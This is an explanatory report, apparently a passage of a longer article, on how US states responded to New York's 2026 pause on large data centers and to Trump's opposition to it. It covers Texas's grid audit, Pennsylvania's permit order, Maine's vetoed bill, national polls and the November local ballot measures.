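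The delay in signing the bill has already changed its effect. The bill's pause would last one year from the day Hochul signs it, as Best Law Firms noted, so if she signed it on December 31, new state permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more would stop until the end of 2027. Developers of data centers below the order's threshold have meanwhile had months to start construction, which would exempt them from the bill's pause.

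The bill passed both houses with enough votes to override a veto, but a late-December veto would leave legislators almost no time to override it before their two-year term ended. They would then have to pass a new bill in 2027. Executive Order 62 would remain in force after a veto, so a veto would not give Trump the reversal he demanded.

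## Did other states follow New York or Trump?

By early December 2026, no other state was known to have adopted a statewide pause like New York's, but most states that changed course moved away from Trump's position. Texas, one of the four states he had named as eager for New York's projects, held up hundreds of data centers while it audited them. Pennsylvania made permits harder to get. In November, voters in ten states sided against the industry on nearly every local ballot measure on data centers. Most of this opposition began before Hochul's order, so New York was responsible for only a small part of it.

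### The opposition before July

Maine nearly paused new data centers before New York did. In April 2026, its legislature passed a bill that would have stopped state and local agencies from accepting applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat who was running for the U.S. Senate, vetoed it on April 24.

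In her veto letter, quoted in the Office of the Maine Governor's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center planned for a closed paper mill in Jay. The mill had provided about 22 percent of the town's tax base. The project was expected to create at least 100 permanent jobs, or one for every $5.5 million of investment, compared with one for every $155 million in Genesee County, New York.

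The bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override the veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Mills promised a council to study data centers and signed a separate law excluding them from the state's business development tax incentives.

Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) counted at least 11 states considering a data center moratorium in the spring, and the number had reached 15 by mid-July. Long and Webb reported that only the bills in Maine and New York had reached a governor, and that neither governor had signed. State lawmakers had introduced more than 300 bills on data centers in 2026, so moratoriums were among the rarer proposals.

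Towns and cities moved faster. The Week's *The data center backlash* counted at least 67 towns with temporary bans. In June, San Marcos became the first Texas city with a moratorium, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Residents of Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, voted 10,321 to 1,362 for a permanent ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

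The 75 projects that ran into local opposition in early 2026 were worth about $130 billion. The Week describes them as "blocked or canceled", but The Next Web says only that they were delayed or blocked, and delayed projects can still open.

Some states were also scaling back tax breaks for data centers. Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio, a Republican, paused his state's tax exemption for new data centers after its cost passed $1.5 billion in 2025, ENR reported. Ohio activists wanted a statewide ban on building data centers of 25 megawatts or more. According to MultiState, they needed 413,488 valid signatures by July 1 to put it on the November ballot. It is unclear how many they collected.

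### The national pause that divided Democrats

In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a nationwide pause on data centers. Politicians in both parties objected that the United States had to stay ahead of rival nations, according to NOTUS's *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up ‘Backwards’*.

Representative Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, became the bill's most powerful supporter in late June, when he endorsed a federal moratorium during a debate on more modest bills. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) described his announcement as a surprise that won over few colleagues. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, said a federal moratorium was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment."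 Representative Josh Gottheimer opposed one outright.

Long and Webb called Hochul's temporary, one-state pause a bridge of sorts between moderates like her and progressives like Sanders. Sanders told them that an idea others had dismissed as "radical" months earlier was entering the mainstream.

Voters in some Democratic primaries were more open to moratoriums than the party's leaders. Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* reported on the August victories of Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate who supported state and local moratoriums, and Donavan McKinney, a House candidate who supported a federal one. El-Sayed's opponent, Representative Haley Stevens, did not support state and local moratoriums and had backing from technology companies and utilities. Many issues affect primaries, but these results suggest that supporting a pause did not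 hurt candidates much among Michigan Democrats.

### What did Abbott order in Texas?

Governor Greg Abbott began tightening Texas's rules before Hochul signed her order. On June 10, he directed state energy officials to protect Texans from higher electricity bills, according to Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for broad data center rules* (2026).

On August 3, less than three weeks after Trump predicted that New York's projects would go to states like Texas, Abbott went much further. He ordered an audit of data centers seeking to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state. No project could move forward until the audit was complete, and ERCOT would refuse to connect any that failed. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists what each developer must disclose:

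- tax breaks and other public money it has received or expects
- how much electricity it will use, and how much of that it will generate itself
- how much water it will use, where the water will come from and how the cooling system works
- what it will do about noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors
- who owns and controls the project

Three days later, Abbott's office called the directive a pause on all pending data center connection requests, the law firm Seyfarth reported. ERCOT's queue had more than 1,800 projects, about 90 percent of them data centers. Some reports said Abbott had halted them all.

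The audit turned out to be narrower. ERCOT officials told state regulators on August 14 that the audit would cover the 250 to 300 projects in "Batch Zero", the first group ERCOT planned to study together (Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). ERCOT had already planned to spot-check these projects, but Abbott's order moved the checks to the start of the process and added requirements. By mid-September, ERCOT was planning to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber (2026), in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

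Data centers outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso, are exempt, as are projects that supply their own power and don't need the grid, according to TechSpot. KERA News estimated in *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) that about 300 large data centers could face delays while many others would not.

Even so, the Texas audit delays far more proposed capacity than New York's pause. The Batch Zero projects would need about 200 gigawatts, roughly 17 times the data center requests in New York's queue. Many of these projects may never be built, as is also true of those in New York, and ERCOT expected the audit to take only "several months". Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, and DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* both report that ERCOT aimed to finish by December.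 In early December, it was unclear whether it had.

Critics in both parties said the order was too weak. Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, called it "all hat and no cattle" and wanted a law instead. State Representative Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic opponent in November, dismissed it as too little, too late. Abbott promised to ask the legislature in 2027 for tougher rules and an end to the state's tax break for data centers (Levy 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*).

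Trump was much gentler with Abbott than he had been with Hochul. In an interview published on August 7, he said Texas seemed to be "sort of as against data centers" and called that "a mistake", but added "I'm not taking positions." In FOX 7 Austin's *Texas Gov. Abbott defends data center pause*, an Abbott spokesperson defended the policy as a way to protect Texans and their power and water. Abbott did not back down, and later that month he said data center companies had "dug their own grave" by failing to win over communities.

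### What did Shapiro order in Pennsylvania?

Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat running for reelection, signed his own executive order on August 18. It lets developers keep building, but the state will not issue them any permits until they have all required local approvals. Previously, a developer could get state permits and start moving earth before the town had approved the zoning, which pressured local officials to approve it.

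For data centers above 25 megawatts, the order creates an easy route and a hard one. Meyer (2026), in *What Shapiro’s new data center order does*, explains how they work:

- Developers who sign a binding agreement to meet the governor's standards can get permits one at a time, as each application is ready.
- Developers who refuse must submit every application before the state issues a single permit. If one document is missing, they have to start over. They also lose the exemption from Pennsylvania's 6 percent sales tax.

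The standards require developers to pay for the power plants and lines they need. At least 10 percent of a data center's energy must come from clean and reliable sources within the state, rising to 32 percent by 2035. The developer must invest at least $250 million and create at least 200 construction jobs and 50 well-paid permanent ones. The investment and job minimums are low for a large project. Stream's plan for Genesee County would easily exceed the minimums for investment and permanent jobs.

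The announcement from Shapiro's office makes the policy sound stricter than it is. *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (Office of the Pennsylvania Governor, 2026) first describes the standards as a condition of any permit review, then sets out a route for developers who refuse them. The administration expects that route to be so difficult, though, that hardly anyone will succeed with it.

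Shapiro also wanted to discourage speculative proposals, which he said were "scaring our communities". Public databases listed more than 100 data center projects in Pennsylvania. Only 58 had discussed permits with the state, 15 had applied for one, and five had all the permits for their first phase.

| | New York | Texas | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of order | July 14 | August 3 | August 18 |
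| What the state withholds | Discretionary environmental permits | Connections to the ERCOT grid | Environmental permits |
| Main projects affected | 50 megawatts or more | Batch Zero, about 250 to 300 projects | Above 25 megawatts |
| What a developer must do | Wait for the statewide review | Pass the audit | Win local approval, then follow the easy or hard route |
| Expected end | When DPS submits the final review | When ERCOT finishes the audit | None |

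A developer in Pennsylvania can work toward a permit by meeting the state's conditions, while one covered by New York's pause has to wait. But New York's pause is supposed to end, and Pennsylvania's conditions stay until a governor changes them, so a company that can't get a town's consent might prefer New York's approach.

### Has any other state adopted a statewide pause?

No other state was known to have followed New York with a statewide moratorium by early December. Meyer wrote in August that "several states" had enacted moratoriums, but did not name them. That claim conflicts with the July count, in which no state bill had become law, and with descriptions of Hochul's order as the first statewide pause. Texas comes closest, though it exempts anyone who can operate without ERCOT's grid.

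State legislatures mostly work in the first half of the year, so few had a chance to pass a bill between Hochul's order and December. The absence of imitators is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Governors could have acted alone, as Hochul did, but the two who made the biggest moves that summer chose other methods.

### Republicans who backed limits

In Pennsylvania, state treasurer Stacy Garrity, a Republican candidate for governor, was closer to Hochul's position than Shapiro was. She wanted to pause all new data center development and accused Shapiro of changing course because public opinion had shifted, according to Axios' *Shapiro puts new guardrails on Pa. data centers* (2026).

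Other Republicans also supported limits. Ken Paxton, the party's Senate nominee in Texas, backed Abbott's pause, and Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, called for halting or restricting certain projects, according to Berkemeyer in *Trump Warns Americans Are About To ‘Kill The Golden Goose’*. Representative Nancy Mace had supported a pause in South Carolina since May.

Candidates also used data centers to attack their opponents. In Wisconsin, Representative Tom Tiffany, a Republican running for governor, released an ad about "Data Center David Crowley", the Democratic executive of Milwaukee County. In Ohio, Democrats used the issue against Senator Jon Husted, a Republican. A memo from the National Republican Senatorial Committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump mocks data center opponents as wanting to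 stay ‘backwards and poor’* (2026).

These candidates risked little by criticizing data centers, because a senator cannot withhold a state permit and attacking an opponent's record does not commit a candidate to a policy. Long and Webb reported in July that most Republicans in Congress still preferred the Ratepayer Protection Pledge to a pause. Abbott is better evidence of a real disagreement with Trump, because he had the power to hold up projects and used it.

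### Trump's August statements

Trump became more enthusiastic about data centers as other Republicans grew more cautious. In mid-August he said that if he were a mayor or governor he would want one because the jobs and taxes were "enormous" (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026, *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers*). He conceded that the industry needed "a little public relations help".

He also exaggerated what his administration had done about electricity. On August 21, he said data centers "now are mandated by me" to build their own power supply. Blake pointed out in *I feel your pain vs. ‘let Data Reign’* that no such mandate existed, because the companies' pledge is voluntary. Two days later, in an interview with his former lawyer Michael Cohen, Trump said data centers were not taking power from the grid. Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"*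 reports that some are building their own plants, but others will use the grid.

Trump made his sharpest remarks on August 31, when he wrote on Truth Social that "the only reason" for communities to reject data centers was "if they want to end up being backwards and poor." If they wanted to be "successful and rich", he wrote, they should "let Data Reign". He warned that Americans who killed "the Golden Goose" would have only themselves to blame, and said of data centers that "there are plenty of other places that want them."

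JD Vance tried to soften this within hours. Campaigning in Michigan, he blamed the backlash mostly on higher utility bills, which he called "a real problem". He also told reporters that Trump meant companies have to build power plants along with their data centers. Gizmodo (2026) noted that Vance was crediting Trump with things that were not in the post. In effect, Vance accepted utility bills as a reason for opposing data centers on the same day that Trump said there was only one reason, an insulting one.

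The industry was also trying persuasion through Build American AI, an advocacy group with $50 million to spend on defending data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios' *Let data reign* contrasted the group's campaign with Trump's blunt approach and reported that his post had frustrated and confused some of his supporters.

A vote in Virginia soon made the description "backwards and poor" harder to defend. By September 18, Loudoun County's board had voted to pause new data center applications, according to a headline carried by DCD. The county gets nearly half its property tax revenue from data centers, so its leaders almost certainly knew how much money was involved. They may have wanted data centers but decided that the county had enough.

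Trump's claim about "plenty of other places" was also weaker than it had been in July. Of the four states he had named, Texas was auditing projects and Arizona had paused new tax exemptions in June. Many communities, including Jay, still wanted data centers, but the number of states that would accept them without conditions was shrinking.

### What did national polls ask?

National pollsters mostly asked people about a data center near their home, or about bills and other effects. None of the polls below included a question on whether a state should pause permits.

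| Poll | Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2026 | Building a data center in your community | 71% opposed |
| Pew Research Center | 2026 | Effects on the environment, home energy costs and nearby quality of life | More said negative than positive |
| Reuters/Ipsos | June 2026 | Whether AI will raise your electricity bills | 77% worried that it will |
| Fox News | Summer 2026 | Building an AI data center in your area | 70% opposed |
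| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Reported in August 2026 | Building a new data center in your community | 61% opposed |

Majorities of Democrats (75 percent), independents (74 percent) and Republicans (63 percent) were opposed in the Gallup poll. Gallup published the results on May 13 (Mitchell, 2026, *Can Trump Save Public Perception of Data Centers?*), two months before Hochul's order. Annenberg found that 54 percent of Republicans were opposed.

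Fox News found almost the same level of opposition in the summer as Gallup had in March, which suggests that New York's pause did not create it. But the Annenberg poll showed a 12-point rise in four months, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development*. WHYY reported this on August 18, five weeks after New York's order, so at least part of the rise probably came before the order.

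Attitudes were less settled a year before. In a September 2025 poll cited by Fortune (2025), 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby. Some of the other 56 percent may have had no opinion, but 44 percent is still much more support than Gallup's results allow.

The 77 percent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who worry that AI will raise electricity bills might want a pause, or might be satisfied with a rule that makes companies pay. Trump, Hochul, Abbott and Shapiro all say they want companies to pay, so the result doesn't show more support for any one of them.

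### The November ballot measures

On November 3, voters in 10 states voted on 41 local measures, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that nearly all the results went against data centers (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, November 2026). Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota (*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, November 2026).

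The measures would restrict construction in different ways, and many were about particular places or projects. Canary Media's spring preview described two planned for the fall. Boulder City, Nevada, would ask whether a data center could use a city-owned plot, and Janesville, Wisconsin, would consider new hurdles for a data center at a former General Motors plant.

These results are more concrete than a poll because the voters knew what they were deciding and the outcome could affect real projects. But the towns were not a random sample of the country, since residents are most likely to demand a vote where a project has already angered them. Opponents usually win where they are organized enough to get a question on the ballot, but that doesn't mean 40 out of 41 American towns would reject a data center.

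The number of measures had grown quickly. In the spring, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures in four states for the whole year. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because towns often finalize their November ballots over the summer.

### How much of this came from New York?

Other states probably did not follow either New York or Trump much. Shapiro announced his standards on February 3 and published the details on May 27, according to DLA Piper's *Pennsylvania Executive Order establishes state compliance framework for data center development* (2026). He then asked the legislature to write them into law and turned to an executive order when Republicans in the state senate would not act. Abbott issued his first directive five weeks before Hochul's order. The moratorium bills in 15 states, the retreat from tax breaks in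 Ohio and Arizona, the Gallup poll and the 75 stalled projects also came before her order.

Neither governor cited New York when announcing his order, and neither copied its terms. This is only modest evidence that they weren't following New York, since a Republican governor of Texas probably wouldn't credit Hochul even if he had borrowed her idea.

Texas is the state most likely to have been influenced by New York. Abbott asked for new rules in June but did not hold up projects until August, after Hochul had shown that a governor could do so and survive the criticism. But he also had his own reasons to act. Crowds were filling city council meetings across Texas to complain about water, noise and electricity bills, he faced an election in three months, and ERCOT had requests for more than five times the state's record peak demand.

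New York's order may have done more to change what politicians considered reasonable. From July 14, anyone proposing a pause on large data centers could cite New York as the first state to impose one. This kind of influence is hard to measure, but the industry feared it from the start. The best test will come in 2027, when legislatures return and decide whether to revive the moratorium bills that failed in 2026.

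Trump had even less visible influence on the states. No governor was known to have dropped a restriction at his request. Abbott had more reason than Hochul to please him, but continued his audit after Trump called Texas's position a mistake.
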